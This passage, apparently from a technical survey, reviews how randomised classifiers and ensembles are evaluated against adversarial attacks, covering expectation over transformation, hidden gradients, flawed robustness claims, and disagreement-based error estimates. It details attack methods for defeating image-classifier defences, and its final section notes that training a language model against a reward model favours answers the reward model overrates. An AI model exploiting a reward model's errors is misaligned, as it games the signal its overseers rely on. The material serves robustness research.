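| Clothing, infinite mixture | 14.3% | 55.3% | 52.0% |
| CIFAR-10, dropout rate 0.3 | 7.3% | 57.4% | 57.2% |
| CIFAR-10, dropout rate 0.6 | 6.3% | 52.8% | 53.0% |

The infinite mixture has the same architecture as the Bayesian network, but its training objective lets its draws differ more from one another. Changing the number of draws used for the prediction made almost no difference, except for the infinite mixture. Its ordinary error also fell, from 20.9% with one draw to 14.3% with 100.

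The number of draws the attacker used mattered more. On CIFAR-100, Däubener and Fischer used an adversarially trained network whose last-layer weights were drawn at random. Its accuracy under attack was 48.0% when the attacker used one draw, 45.0% with five and 43.9% with ten. The average cosine of the angle rose from 0.20 to 0.26 and then 0.27. These cosines are so low partly because of the randomness and partly because the attack moved every pixel by the same amount, so it would not have followed the gradient exactly even without randomness.

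The results also fit the fourth conclusion. The infinite mixture's gradients varied about three times as much between draws as those of the Bayesian network, and its resampled error with 100 draws was 11.5 percentage points lower. The network with the higher dropout rate also had more variable predictions, a shorter average gradient and a lower resampled error. Projected gradient descent with 100 steps caused more errors in both pairs of networks but did not change the order within either pair. It drew new weights or masks at every step, so even an attack with one draw per step used 100 draws.

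But part of the infinite mixture's advantage came from a weakness in the attack. The mixture's probabilities were often so close to 0 or 1 that the attack had almost no loss gradient to follow. When Däubener and Fischer calculated the gradient from the scores before softmax, the attack became more effective against the infinite mixture but not against the Bayesian network.

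## Randomised classifiers that were tested too weakly

A resampled error can be low because a new ensemble doesn't share the old one's failures, or because the attack on the old one was weak. Suppose an attack alters 100 photographs and fools the first ensemble on 10 of them, and a second ensemble errs on 6. If a better attack would have fooled both ensembles on 95, the resampled error of 6% mostly reflects the weak attack. This happens easily with randomised classifiers, because randomness disrupts the search for errors.

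### Expectation over transformation

Projected gradient descent follows the gradient of the loss, but a randomised classifier has a different gradient on every draw. An attacker who uses one draw per step therefore takes many steps in directions that work only for that draw. The standard remedy is expectation over transformation (EOT), in which the attacker samples several fresh draws at each step and averages their gradients to find an input that fools the classifier on average.

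Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues introduced EOT in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) to handle random changes in an object's appearance on camera. They designed a texture for a 3D-printed turtle while sampling random poses, lighting, camera noise and printing errors. In 100 photographs of the finished turtle, an ImageNet classifier called it a rifle 82 times, gave another wrong label 16 times and recognised it twice. They also altered 1,000 flat images and tested each under 1,000 new random transformations, which produced the attacker's chosen label 96.4% of the time on average. Measuring resampled error involves the same precaution of testing on new random draws, but the draws are of the classifier rather than the camera's view.

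In *Comment on Adv-BNN* (2019), Zimmermann showed how much averaging matters for a Bayesian network. The network, Adv-BNN, had adversarial training and drew its weights at random for each prediction. Its developers had attacked it with one new draw per step. Zimmermann averaged the gradients over several draws and obtained these robust accuracies on STL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes:

| | Limit 0.035 | Limit 0.07 |
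|---|---|---|
| Adv-BNN, one draw per step | 37.6% | 21.1% |
| Adv-BNN, averaged gradients | 30.3% | 8.6% |
| Ordinary network with adversarial training | 30.6% | 10.8% |

The Bayesian network's apparent advantage came entirely from the weaker attack.

### The loss of the average and the average loss

Researchers use the name EOT for two different attacks. Let $p_m$ be the probability that draw $m$ gives to the true label. The attacker can maximise either

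$$\underbrace{-\ln\Bigl(\frac{1}{M}\sum_m p_m\Bigr)}_{\text{loss of the average prediction}} \qquad\text{or}\qquad \underbrace{-\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \ln p_m}_{\text{average loss}}$$

Averaging the gradients over draws, as Zimmermann did, follows the gradient of the average loss. The turtle's designers also averaged the log probabilities. But a Bayesian network or deep ensemble averages its members' probabilities before it answers, so the loss of the average prediction matches its behaviour. Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) recommend this loss for that reason in *Attacking Bayes*, and describe the average loss as a weaker target.

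An example with three draws and two labels shows the difference:

| Altered image | Probabilities of the true label | Average | Loss of the average | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.01, 0.90, 0.90 | 0.603 (right) | 0.505 | 1.605 |
| Second | 0.40, 0.40, 0.40 | 0.400 (wrong) | 0.916 | 0.916 |

An attacker who maximises the average loss prefers the first image, although the ensemble still classifies it correctly. This is because one member is badly wrong on that image, and log loss grows without limit as the probability a member gives the correct class approaches zero.

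The same thing happens at each step of the search. With two labels, the average of the members' losses weights the gradient of each member's score by $1-p_m$. For the first image the weights are 0.99, 0.10 and 0.10, so 83% of the total weight goes to the member that is already wrong. The loss of the average prediction weights each gradient by $p_m(1-p_m)$, which gives 0.0099, 0.09 and 0.09. Only 5% goes to the wrong member, so the attack concentrates on the two that are still right.

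### Hidden gradients

Randomness is one of three ways a classifier can leave an attacker without a useful gradient, according to *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018). If the classifier is random, a single draw gives a poor estimate of the gradient. A classifier can also contain an operation, such as rounding, that has no gradient or a misleading one. In very deep computations, the gradient can shrink to nothing or become too large to use.

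"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defences from one 2018 conference whose designers claimed they could withstand an attacker who knew the weights. Seven relied on hidden gradients, and the paper's new attacks broke six of those completely and one partially. The attacker knew how the randomness was distributed but not which draw would come next, so an attack on a randomised defence had to work on fresh draws.

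Gradients can also vanish by accident, as they nearly did for Däubener and Fischer's infinite mixture. If a network gives one label a score 1,000 points above the others, the computer rounds the loss to exactly 0. The gradient is then 0 even if the decision boundary is close, and the evaluator may count the image as robust.

### Mutual information as an alarm

*Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (Smith and Gal, 2018) starts from the hypothesis that adversarial images lie away from natural ones, where the training data do little to constrain a Bayesian network. Networks sampled from its posterior should therefore disagree about these images, and the resulting uncertainty could be used to detect them. Total uncertainty is also high for images that are simply ambiguous, so Smith and Gal expected mutual information, which measures the epistemic part, to work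 better.

The test used photographs of cats and dogs, and a large pretrained network with dropout before its last layer and 20 passes per image. Half of the unattacked images had random noise added, and pixels could change by up to 5 on the 0-to-255 scale. The table gives the chance that an attacked image had higher uncertainty than an unattacked one.

| Attack | Total uncertainty | Mutual information |
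|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 0.426 | 0.557 |
| Many steps | 0.071 | 0.728 |
| Many steps with momentum | 0.048 | 0.657 |

Mutual information distinguished attacked images from clean ones better than guessing, but total uncertainty was usually lower for the attacked images because the attacks had pushed the network towards confident wrong answers.

Smith and Gal also identified a weakness in using mutual information as an alarm. Mutual information can't exceed total entropy, so an attack that makes the averaged prediction confident enough pushes both close to zero. At 99.9% confidence with two labels, the entropy is 0.011 bits, so the mutual information is at most 0.011 bits. Smith and Gal found meaningless images that their dropout network for handwritten digits classified confidently, and attributed this to dropout being a crude approximation to the posterior. They did not claim that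 dropout was a convincing defence, but suggested that better approximations would make models harder to fool.

### Feng and colleagues' re-examination

Feng and colleagues first checked the code behind this result and found three errors:

- The network's normalisation layers, which rescale activations, were still in training mode and used averages over each batch of images. Clean, noisy and attacked images went through in separate batches, so those averages could reveal which group an image belonged to.
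- The code cut the pixel values of the noisy images to between 0 and 1, although the scale ran to 255. This removed most of the content and made the images look alike, so the network's members hardly disagreed about them.
- The attack applied softmax twice.

The third error occurred in all the re-examined studies. Bayesian networks output averaged probabilities, but standard attack software is designed for scores and applies softmax to whatever it receives. With two labels, this turns a probability of 100% into $e/(e+1) = 73\%$ and 0% into 27%, so the attack optimises a much flatter loss than the real one. With all three errors corrected, detection was no better than chance, and mutual information had no advantage over total uncertainty.

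Feng and colleagues also re-examined claims that Bayesian networks keep giving the right label under attack. Carbone and colleagues had reported in 2020 that robustness to gradient attacks followed from averaging over the posterior, and Bortolussi and colleagues had repeated the claim in 2022. Their code averaged gradients, applied softmax twice and produced scores so large that many gradients were zero. On handwritten digits, the corrected attack changed the results completely:

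| Method | Reported robust accuracy | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 97.0% | 2.2% |
| Variational inference | 93.8% | 0.1% |

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) is a form of MCMC. Feng and colleagues dispute the experiments but not the accompanying theory, which concerns networks with unlimited data. A third case is a 2021 paper by Zhang, Hua and others. Its attack used a single draw of the weights and a step size tens of thousands of times larger than the limit, so every step moved most pixels to one edge of the allowed set or the other.

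They then ran their own tests on HMC, dropout, variational inference with an independent Gaussian for each weight, and a newer version of variational inference that fits the distribution of the network's outputs instead of its weights. The three tasks were labelling attacked images, detecting them, and detecting images from an unfamiliar source that an attacker had altered to look familiar. The attack used 40 gradient steps, with ten draws per step.

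For detection, they added a second stage of 40 steps that lowered the uncertainty after the label had changed. Unlike ACE, this attack does not need the true labels.

To score detection, they mixed ordinary and attacked images in equal numbers and rejected the most uncertain ones first. Average selective accuracy is the accuracy on the remaining images, averaged over rejection rates from 0% to 99%. If the network is right on every ordinary image and wrong on every attacked one, rejecting at random scores 50%. Feng and colleagues give 12.5% as the floor, for a detector that rejects all the ordinary images first. That figure treats accuracy as falling in a straight line. In fact, after rejecting a share $r$ of the images the accuracy is $(0.5-r)/(1-r)$, so the exact floor is slightly higher:

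$$\int_0^{0.5}\frac{0.5-r}{1-r}\,dr = 0.5 - 0.5\ln 2 \approx 15.3\%$$

These are the results for small networks trained on handwritten digits:

| Method | Robust accuracy | Selective accuracy, attacked images | Selective accuracy, unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 0.6% | 60.2% | 47.2% |
| Dropout | 0.5% | 27.3% | 20.0% |
| Variational, weights | 0.6% | 20.3% | 18.0% |
| Variational, outputs | 0.6% | 17.5% | 15.5% |

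An ordinary network of the same design had a robust accuracy of 1.1%, so averaging over the posterior did not protect the label. On CIFAR-10, the three methods other than HMC had robust accuracies of 4% to 5%, similar to an ordinary network's, and scored about 20% at detecting attacked images. They scored 15% at detecting unfamiliar images, which is close to the lowest possible score. The attacker had altered only the unfamiliar images, and the networks rejected the familiar ones instead.

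Attacking with a single gradient step would have given a very different impression. Under that attack, the last method in the table had a robust accuracy of 42% and a selective accuracy of 89% on attacked digits.

HMC is a partial exception because its score of 60.2% is better than random rejection, although Feng and colleagues describe all the methods as failing. This fits Smith and Gal's expectation that a better posterior gives better warnings, and Bekasov and Murray's finding that MCMC gave the two classes nearly equal probabilities at its worst points on the two spheres. But the advantage didn't extend to clothing pictures, where HMC scored 41.3%. The network also had only about 100,000 parameters, and whether HMC would help in a larger one is unknown because running it there would take too much computing power.

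### Ensembles that pick one member

A randomised ensemble picks one of its members at random for each input and returns its answer. It takes no more computation to run than a single network, and the attacker doesn't know which member will answer. The usual test was projected gradient descent on the members' average loss, which can be computed exactly when there are only two or three members. In *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022), Dbouk and Shanbhag proved that this attack can miss errors even when the members are linear.

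An ensemble picks at random between two linear classifiers that both label an input correctly. The first classifier's boundary is 0.9 to the east of the input, the second's is 0.9 to the north, and the attacker can move the input by 1. Moving it east crosses the first boundary, so the ensemble is wrong half the time. Moving it north-east shifts it only 0.71 east and 0.71 north, so it crosses neither boundary.

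Suppose each score equals the distance to the boundary. The average loss is then 0.54 after moving east and 0.60 after moving north-east. An attacker who maximises it perfectly will therefore move north-east and report that the ensemble is always right. Attacking the average prediction also targets the wrong quantity, because this ensemble never averages its members' predictions. The attacker has to target the error rate over random choices of a member.

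Dbouk and Shanbhag's attack, ARC, does this directly. At each step it takes the members in turn, starting with the one the ensemble uses most often:

1. Find the shortest way across that member's nearest boundary, treating the network as linear close to the current input.
2. Add a move in that direction, large enough to fool the member if its boundary is within reach, and scale the total back to the permitted step size.
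3. Keep the new input only if the ensemble's expected accuracy has not risen.

For linear classifiers with two labels, they proved that ARC always finds an error if one exists and all the members start out right.

They tested ARC on ensembles of two networks, the second trained on attacks against the first. With ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 and a perturbation limit of 8/255, the ensemble's robust accuracy was 61.1% under the usual attack but 40.7% under ARC, which is lower than the 45.7% of a single adversarially trained network. The same reversal occurred with all five architectures they tried. Under ARC, the best policy was to always use the first network.

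Starting the usual attack from ten random points and keeping the one with the highest average loss should make it stronger, but robust accuracy rose from 61.1% to 63.0%. This was a warning sign that average loss was the wrong target, since a better search for it produced fewer errors.

### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

In *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024), Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed a defence that combined randomness with an unusual way of aggregating predictions. They had observed that when an attack changes the final layer's prediction from dog to car, earlier layers can still predict dog. The network receives several copies of an image at different resolutions, each with random noise, shifts and colour changes. Classifiers attached to its intermediate layers each score every label.

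A rule called CrossMax combines the layers' scores. It subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, then does the same for each label across the layers. In the released code, a label's final score is its third-highest across the layers, so no single layer can decide the outcome. Without adversarial training, the defence reached about 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack, comparable to the best networks at the time. Attacks on it also changed images in ways that people could interpret, which is common in robust networks.

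In *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (2024), Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues showed that the defence was masking its gradients. They plotted the loss surface around an image and found many spikes. Fixing the randomness made the surface much smoother, and averaging over many random draws removed most of the spikes.

They also tested the original attack on a case with a known answer. They retrained the last layer so that every input had an error within the limit. A sound attack should then always succeed, but the original attack succeeded only 60% of the time.

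The main step in their own attack was to replace CrossMax with a plain average, find altered images that fooled this simpler network, and run the real defence on them. The table gives the defence's accuracy on 100 images, using networks trained with the released code. The attack starts as gradient descent, and each row adds something to the attack in the row above it.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
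|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Gradient descent, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Search with a plain average | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradients averaged over draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |

They then refined the images on the real defence, restarting several times, and tested the successful ones with fresh randomness. The first version of their paper reported final accuracies of 3.5% and 0.3%, but these were wrong. In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025), Fort explains that each round limited the change from the previous round's output instead of from the original image, so the total permitted change grew by about 8/255 per round and could reach 160/255 after 20 rounds.

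Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the mistake. In their corrected version, robust accuracy fell from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100. Random guessing would give 10% and 1%, so the defence retained some robustness on CIFAR-100.

Fort reports a preliminary robust accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version of the network, and argues that some of the remaining failures should not count. If a change within the limit really alters what an image shows, the original label is no longer right. At a lecture, most of the audience, like the network, labelled an attacked image of a house as a road and an attacked image of the sea as a mountain. But the audience saw two selected images and chose from a short list of labels, so their answers don't show how many of the failures are of this kind.

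### Tests for a credible resampled error

An evaluator who reports a low resampled error should show that the attack was strong enough to find shared failures.

The first is to use more draws at each step until the error stops rising. In the earlier example based on Däubener and Fischer's angles, the attack needed about 100 draws to reach 95% of its full strength. Taking more steps with fresh draws also helps, which is probably why 500 steps of plain gradient descent beat AutoAttack on "Ensemble everything everywhere".

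An attack can give a stable result and still be too weak if it maximises the wrong quantity. Dbouk and Shanbhag's ensembles had so few members that the usual attack needed no sampling, and it still missed many errors. The attack should maximise the loss of the mean prediction if the classifier averages its draws, and the expected error rate if it answers with one of them. Feng and colleagues also recommend attacking a fixed version of the network, for example by drawing a few sets of weights and keeping them throughout the attack. If the resulting images fool the random network more often than images from a direct attack on it, the direct attack was too weak.

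Larger changes to the images provide another test. If each pixel can move by half its range, an attacker can turn every image the same grey. The classifier then has to treat all the images alike, so with ten equally common labels its expected accuracy is at most 10%. With the full range, the attacker can replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, and accuracy should fall to zero. If an unlimited attack sometimes fails, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner take that as a sign of hidden gradients.

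For resampled error, the evaluator should run this test on both ensembles. When the attack can change pixels across their full range, it can replace the cat with the photograph of the dog, which almost any accurate ensemble would label a dog. If the attack always fools the first ensemble but the second still does well, the attack relies on peculiarities of the first and misses failures that both share.

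Passing such tests doesn't prove that an attack is strong. According to *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape* (2022), checks for hidden gradients have become a requirement in research on randomised defences. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) argues that the usual list of checks is misleading. Retraining the last layer so that every input has a known error nearby allows a more direct test, because we can then measure how often the attack misses an error that exists.

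The evaluator should also measure the distance between each finished image and the original. In the attack on "Ensemble everything everywhere", the change in each round was within the limit but the total change exceeded it, which an evaluator could detect only by comparing the finished images with the originals.

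## Errors that independently trained models share

An evaluator who has the true labels can see shared errors directly, because they raise the resampled error. Without labels, the evaluator can only count how often the networks give different answers. In the earlier example, two networks each misclassify 500 of 10,000 photographs and share 300 of those mistakes. If they give the same wrong label on all 300, they disagree on 400 photographs, the 200 that only the first network gets wrong and the 200 that only the second gets wrong. The count misses the 300 shared errors, which look the same as right answers.

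Suppose both networks have an error rate of $e$, give the same wrong label on a share $s$ of the inputs, and never give two different wrong labels. Their disagreement rate is then $d = 2(e-s)$, so

$$e = \frac{d}{2} + s$$

Finding $s$ requires labels. In the example, a disagreement rate of 4% means that the error rate is at least 2%, but sets no upper limit on it. Evaluators still often use disagreement between freshly trained models as a stand-in for error, because unlabelled data are easy to get.

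### When disagreement equals error

Suppose a great many networks from the same recipe label photographs as cats or dogs. Group the photographs by the share $q$ of networks that vote "cat", and assume that these shares are calibrated, so that a fraction $q$ of the photographs in each group really do show cats. A network picked at random is wrong if it votes "dog" on a cat or "cat" on a dog:

$$\text{error} = q(1-q) + (1-q)q = 2q(1-q)$$

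Two networks picked at random disagree if one votes "cat" and the other "dog":

$$\text{disagreement} = q(1-q) + (1-q)q = 2q(1-q)$$

The two rates are equal in every group and therefore over the whole dataset. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) give this proof in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*. They also give a version for more than two labels, which requires calibration only on average over the labels.

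The equality does not hold for individual photographs. Suppose ten photographs have $q = 0.9$, and nine show cats and one shows a dog. Two random networks disagree 18% of the time on each photograph. A random network is wrong 10% of the time on each cat but 90% on the dog. Disagreement matches the average error only because its overestimates on the cats cancel its underestimate on the dog. An attacker who submits only pictures like the dog can cause an error rate of 90% while disagreement stays at 18%.

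If the vote shares are not calibrated and a fraction $r$ of the group shows cats, the difference is

$$\text{error} - \text{disagreement} = (q-r)(2q-1)$$

For $q = 0.9$ and $r = 0.7$, the error is 34% and disagreement is still 18%. When all the networks predict "cat", disagreement is zero whatever the error rate.

Kirsch and Gal (2022) simplify the argument in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*. The rate at which two random ensemble members disagree is the error rate one would predict for the ensemble if its vote shares were the true label probabilities. The theorem also applies to a single network if one draws two random labels from its probabilities and compares them.

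### Two training runs and an unlabelled test set

Nakkiran and Bansal reported in 2020 that two networks trained on separate datasets disagree about as often as each one errs. Jiang and colleagues found that this nearly holds even when both networks train on the same data. Each row of the table shows averages over 100 networks, each trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. The last column gives a measure of the ensemble's calibration error. By Jiang and colleagues' theorem, the difference between error and disagreement can't exceed this measure.

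| What differs between training runs | Test error | Disagreement | Difference | Limit on the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data and starting weights | 33.6% | 34.8% | 1.2 points | 4.4 points |
| Data | 34.1% | 35.4% | 1.3 points | 4.9 points |
| Starting weights | 33.7% | 30.7% | 3.0 points | 9.8 points |
| Order of the data | 33.5% | 30.2% | 3.3 points | 10.1 points |

These figures also show that the networks share many errors. In the third row, both networks must be wrong on at least $33.7 - 30.7/2 \approx 18.4\%$ of the photographs, so at least 54% of one network's mistakes are also mistakes for the other. If their mistakes were independent, the figure would be about 34%. Whenever the disagreement rate equals the error rate, at least half of each network's mistakes must also be mistakes for the other. A good match between the disagreement and error rates is therefore no evidence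 that errors are specific to one training run.

Jiang and colleagues also tried a dataset of photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. They trained networks on one style and tested them on the others. With pretrained networks, disagreement roughly matched the error for every combination of training and test style except photographs to cartoons, photographs to sketches, and sketches to photographs.

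Kirsch and Gal object that the theorem requires calibration on the unlabeled data itself. Checking calibration takes labels, and an evaluator who has them can measure the error directly. Assuming that calibration carries over from other data doesn't solve the problem. Kirsch and Gal trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on its test set and on a similar dataset that adds shrunken ImageNet photographs. Calibration got worse on both as they included inputs with more disagreement, and it was worse overall on the second dataset. The limit on the difference is therefore loosest where an evaluator most needs it. Jiang and colleagues accept that the argument is circular without prior knowledge of calibration.

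The objection applies to the guarantee more than to the pattern. Kirsch and Gal found that test error rose almost linearly with disagreement, and that the gap between the two levelled off even as calibration worsened. The theorem does not explain these results, or why a single pair of networks is usually enough to estimate test error even though an ensemble of two is badly calibrated. Neither study tested inputs chosen to produce shared errors.

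### Models trained to disagree

Instead of waiting for two models to disagree, an evaluator can train a second model, called a critic, to disagree as much as possible. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, use critics to limit a classifier's error on new, unlabelled data. For a classifier $h$ and a critic $h'$, they define the disagreement discrepancy as

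$$\Delta(h,h') = \Pr_{\text{new}}[h \neq h'] - \Pr_{\text{old}}[h \neq h']$$

where the old data come from the training source. If the critic were always right, disagreeing with it would be the same as being wrong, and $\Delta$ would be exactly the rise in error from the old data to the new. The critic that maximises $\Delta$ thus gives a bound:

$$\text{error}_{\text{new}} \le \text{error}_{\text{old}} + \max_{h'} \Delta(h,h') + \text{sampling correction}$$

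Suppose a classifier has an error rate of 5% on the old data, and the worst critic disagrees with it on 2% of the old data and 22% of the new. Its error rate on the new data is then at most 25% plus the correction.

The bound assumes that the true labels differ from the classifier's predictions no more than the worst critic's do. Rosenfeld and Garg defend this assumption on the grounds that nobody picks the true labels in response to the classifier. Training must also find a critic close to the worst one. Otherwise, the bound comes out too low and may be false.

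Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, proved that the usual training losses can fail to find that critic when there are more than two labels. Rosenfeld and Garg's loss compares the critic's score for the classifier's label with the average of its other scores, but the critic disagrees as soon as any one of them is higher. Take two critics, with the score for the classifier's label listed first:

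| Critic's scores | Disagrees? | Rosenfeld and Garg's loss | New loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, −5 | Yes | 2.13 | 0.13 |
| 1, 0, 0 | No | 1.31 | 0.86 |

The older loss is lower for the critic that agrees with the classifier, so minimising it favours that critic. Marchant and colleagues proposed the new loss, $-\ln(1-p)$, where $p$ is the critic's probability for the classifier's label. This loss falls as $p$ falls, however the rest of the probability is spread. They proved that with unlimited data and an unrestricted critic, minimising it on the new data, together with ordinary log loss on the old data, maximises the disagreement discrepancy.

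The new loss found the largest discrepancy in almost 80% of 130 combinations of model and dataset shift. The resulting bounds were more reliable, but when Marchant and colleagues set a small target failure rate, bounds from both losses failed more often than the target.

They then tested the losses on adversarial data from eight datasets, altering up to half of the new images within a fixed limit to make the gap between the true error and the bound as large as possible. Of the three losses, the new one gave the largest discrepancy in 87.5% of cases without an attack and in all cases when half of the images were altered. This shows only that the other losses were weaker, and Marchant and colleagues take the same experiments as a sign that the bound's assumptions may not hold in practice. An attacker chooses inputs in response to the classifier, which undermines Rosenfeld and Garg's defence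 of their main assumption. The critics in the original experiments were also limited, because each was a new linear layer on top of the classifier's frozen network and couldn't use anything in the image that the network's output had discarded.

An evaluator can also use critics to detect harmful changes in the data without giving a bound. The evaluator trains critics to disagree on a small new sample and raises an alarm if they disagree much more often than on familiar data. On heart-disease records with five levels of severity and ten patients per sample, a shifted sample scored higher than an unshifted one with probability 0.908 using the new loss and 0.821 using an older one.

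### Disagreement without epistemic uncertainty

Many researchers use disagreement between models to measure epistemic uncertainty. Young (2026) proves in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* that this disagreement can be far too low or far too high, depending on how the models are trained.

Young uses tasks with a hidden coin flip to show that it can be too low. Every example in a task comes from one region, where the labels are random and don't depend on the coin. The question is about another region, where the label is "yes" 90% of the time after heads and 10% after tails. A network that trains on many such tasks learns to give "yes" a 50% chance, which is the best prediction it can make without knowing how the coin landed.

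Knowing the coin would change the prediction to 90% or 10%, so the epistemic uncertainty is the same as for the two-member ensemble that split 90/10 and 10/90 over a cat, which was 0.531 bits, or 0.368 in the natural-log units Young uses. With enough training, all the members of an ensemble converge on 50%, so their disagreement approaches zero. To represent this uncertainty correctly, half of them would have to answer 90% and half 10%. In ensembles of eight small networks, disagreement fell from 0.231 early in training to 0.00035 after 3,000 times as much training, while the true uncertainty stayed at 0.368.

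A calibration test would not detect the problem, because an answer of 50% is right half the time. More examples from the same region would not help either, although labels from the other region would soon reveal the coin. Young therefore rejects the common definition of epistemic uncertainty as the uncertainty that more data of the same kind would remove.

The proof assumes that the networks can represent the best prediction, that only one prediction is best, and that every training run approaches it. A deep ensemble trained on a single dataset is usually closer to the opposite case, in which many different networks fit the data perfectly. For example, suppose a model predicts $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ and its only training example is $x = (1, 0)$ with a target of 3. Gradient descent moves $w_1$ to 3 but never changes $w_2$, because $x_2 = 0$. For the new input $(1,1)$, the trained model predicts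 3 plus the starting value of $w_2$.

If the starting weights have standard deviation $\alpha$, the ensemble's predictions have variance $\alpha^2$. Changing $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 1 raises the variance from 0.01 to 1 on the same data. For a Bayesian whose prior for $w_2$ has standard deviation $\tau$, the right variance is $\tau^2$, so the ensemble's variance is off by a factor of $(\alpha/\tau)^2$.

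Young proves this for linear models with more weights than examples, noiseless targets and gradient descent run to completion. In a test with 60 weights and 20 examples, the formula matched the variance of 256-member ensembles with a median error of 1.9%. Ordinary deep ensembles fall between Young's two cases, so the theorems don't show that disagreement among their members is useless. But the amount of disagreement depends partly on settings such as the scale of the starting weights, which engineers usually choose for other reasons.

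### What disagreement adds to mean confidence

Disagreement could still help find errors even if it measures epistemic uncertainty badly. Bernardino and Aparicio (2026), in *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons*, consider reviewers who can check only a small share of a classifier's decisions, as in a newsroom that screens videos for fakes. The reviewers can start with the cases where the averaged prediction has the highest entropy or with those where the members disagree most. The entropy is the sum of two terms, one of which is the disagreement.

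In their model, member $m$ gives a two-label case the score

$$a_m = y\mu + u + \varepsilon_m$$

where $y$ is +1 or −1 according to the true label, $\mu$ is the strength of the evidence, $u$ is an error that all members share, and $\varepsilon_m$ is the member's own error. Both errors are Gaussian. The members' own errors have a standard deviation of $\tau_0$ in ordinary cases and $\tau_1$ in unusual ones, while the shared error has a standard deviation of $s$ in both.

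If $\tau_0 = \tau_1$, disagreement adds nothing to the average score, and the best order for the reviewers depends only on how close that average is to zero. If $\tau_1$ is larger, disagreement helps to identify the unusual cases, which are somewhat more error-prone. But for a given average score from $M$ members, knowing whether a case is unusual can change its probability of error by at most

$$\frac{0.23\,(\tau_1^2 - \tau_0^2)}{M s^2}$$

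For $\tau_0 = 0.3$, $\tau_1 = 0.9$ and $s = 0.5$, this is 22 percentage points with three members and 2.2 with thirty. Averaging over more members cancels their individual errors, so the shared error $u$ causes most of the remaining mistakes. $u$ moves every member's score by the same amount, so it creates no difference between the scores.

Bernardino and Aparicio also simulated 40 settings with 3 to 50 members. When reviewers could check 10% of the cases, ranking by disagreement alone caught 13 to 65 percentage points fewer errors than ranking by entropy. A score that combined the average with the spread according to the model gained at most 3.7 points over entropy.

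The theorem assumes that labels are equally common and that individual errors are independent given whether the case is unusual. It applies to ensembles that average scores, but the simulated ensembles averaged probabilities. Bernardino and Aparicio did not test a trained detector, and real networks may break these assumptions. Their result is still a good reason to ask how many errors disagreement catches that mean confidence misses.

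### Searching for a model that disagrees

Members of an ensemble may agree because the training data support only one prediction, or because ordinary training tends to produce similar models. In *Quantification of Uncertainty with Adversarial Models*, Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2023) try to tell these cases apart with a method called QUAM. It keeps the input fixed and searches for a model that fits the training data about as well as the original but gives a different prediction, whereas an ordinary adversarial attack searches for an input that makes a fixed model err.

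Let $w$ be the original weights and $\tilde w$ the new ones, and let $D$ measure how much their predictions differ on input $x$. The search is

$$\max_{\tilde w}\; D\bigl(p(y \mid x, w),\, p(y \mid x, \tilde w)\bigr) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \log p(w \mid \mathcal D) - \log p(\tilde w \mid \mathcal D) \le \gamma$$

where $\mathcal D$ is the training data and $\gamma$ is the permitted loss of fit. In practice, QUAM:

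1. starts from the original weights and chooses a label to aim for,
2. adjusts the weights to make that label more probable for $x$, with a penalty if the training loss rises by more than $\gamma$,
3. repeats the adjustment with a heavier penalty each time,
4. does the same for the other labels, and
5. averages the differences in prediction over all the models it has found, giving more weight to those that fit the training data better.

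If a well-fitting model classifies the picture as a dog, the original model's "cat" label is uncertain, even if five ordinary training runs would all have produced that label. Schweighofer and colleagues compared QUAM with other methods on ImageNet. For each group of images in the first column, the table gives the chance that an image from that group gets a higher uncertainty than an ordinary image. In the last row, the comparison is with a correctly classified image.

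| | Entropy of one network | Ensemble, retrained last layers | Ensemble, separate networks | QUAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images from unfamiliar classes | 0.626 | 0.562 | 0.709 | 0.753 |
| Photographs chosen because a network misclassified them | 0.792 | 0.686 | 0.874 | 0.872 |
| Misclassified ordinary images | 0.867 | 0.657 | 0.780 | 0.904 |

The ensemble whose members differed only in their last layer did worst in every row, probably because its members shared all their other weights. The entropy of a single network detected ordinary mistakes better than either ensemble's disagreement did, which fits Bernardino and Aparicio's simulations.

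For each input, QUAM runs up to one search per label, which means up to a thousand searches for each ImageNet image. To save time, Schweighofer and colleagues changed only the last layer in these tests. They estimate that processing both of the special image sets this way took less computation than training one more ensemble member. QUAM can't find an error that every well-fitting model shares, for example because the training labels are wrong. The difficult photographs came from tests on a different network, so they don't show how QUAM would do against an attacker trying to defeat it.

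### Reward models under pressure

Training a language model to get high scores from a reward model is somewhat like attacking the reward model, because training favours any answer that the reward model overrates, whether or not the answer is good. An ensemble of reward models helps only if its members don't overrate the same answers.

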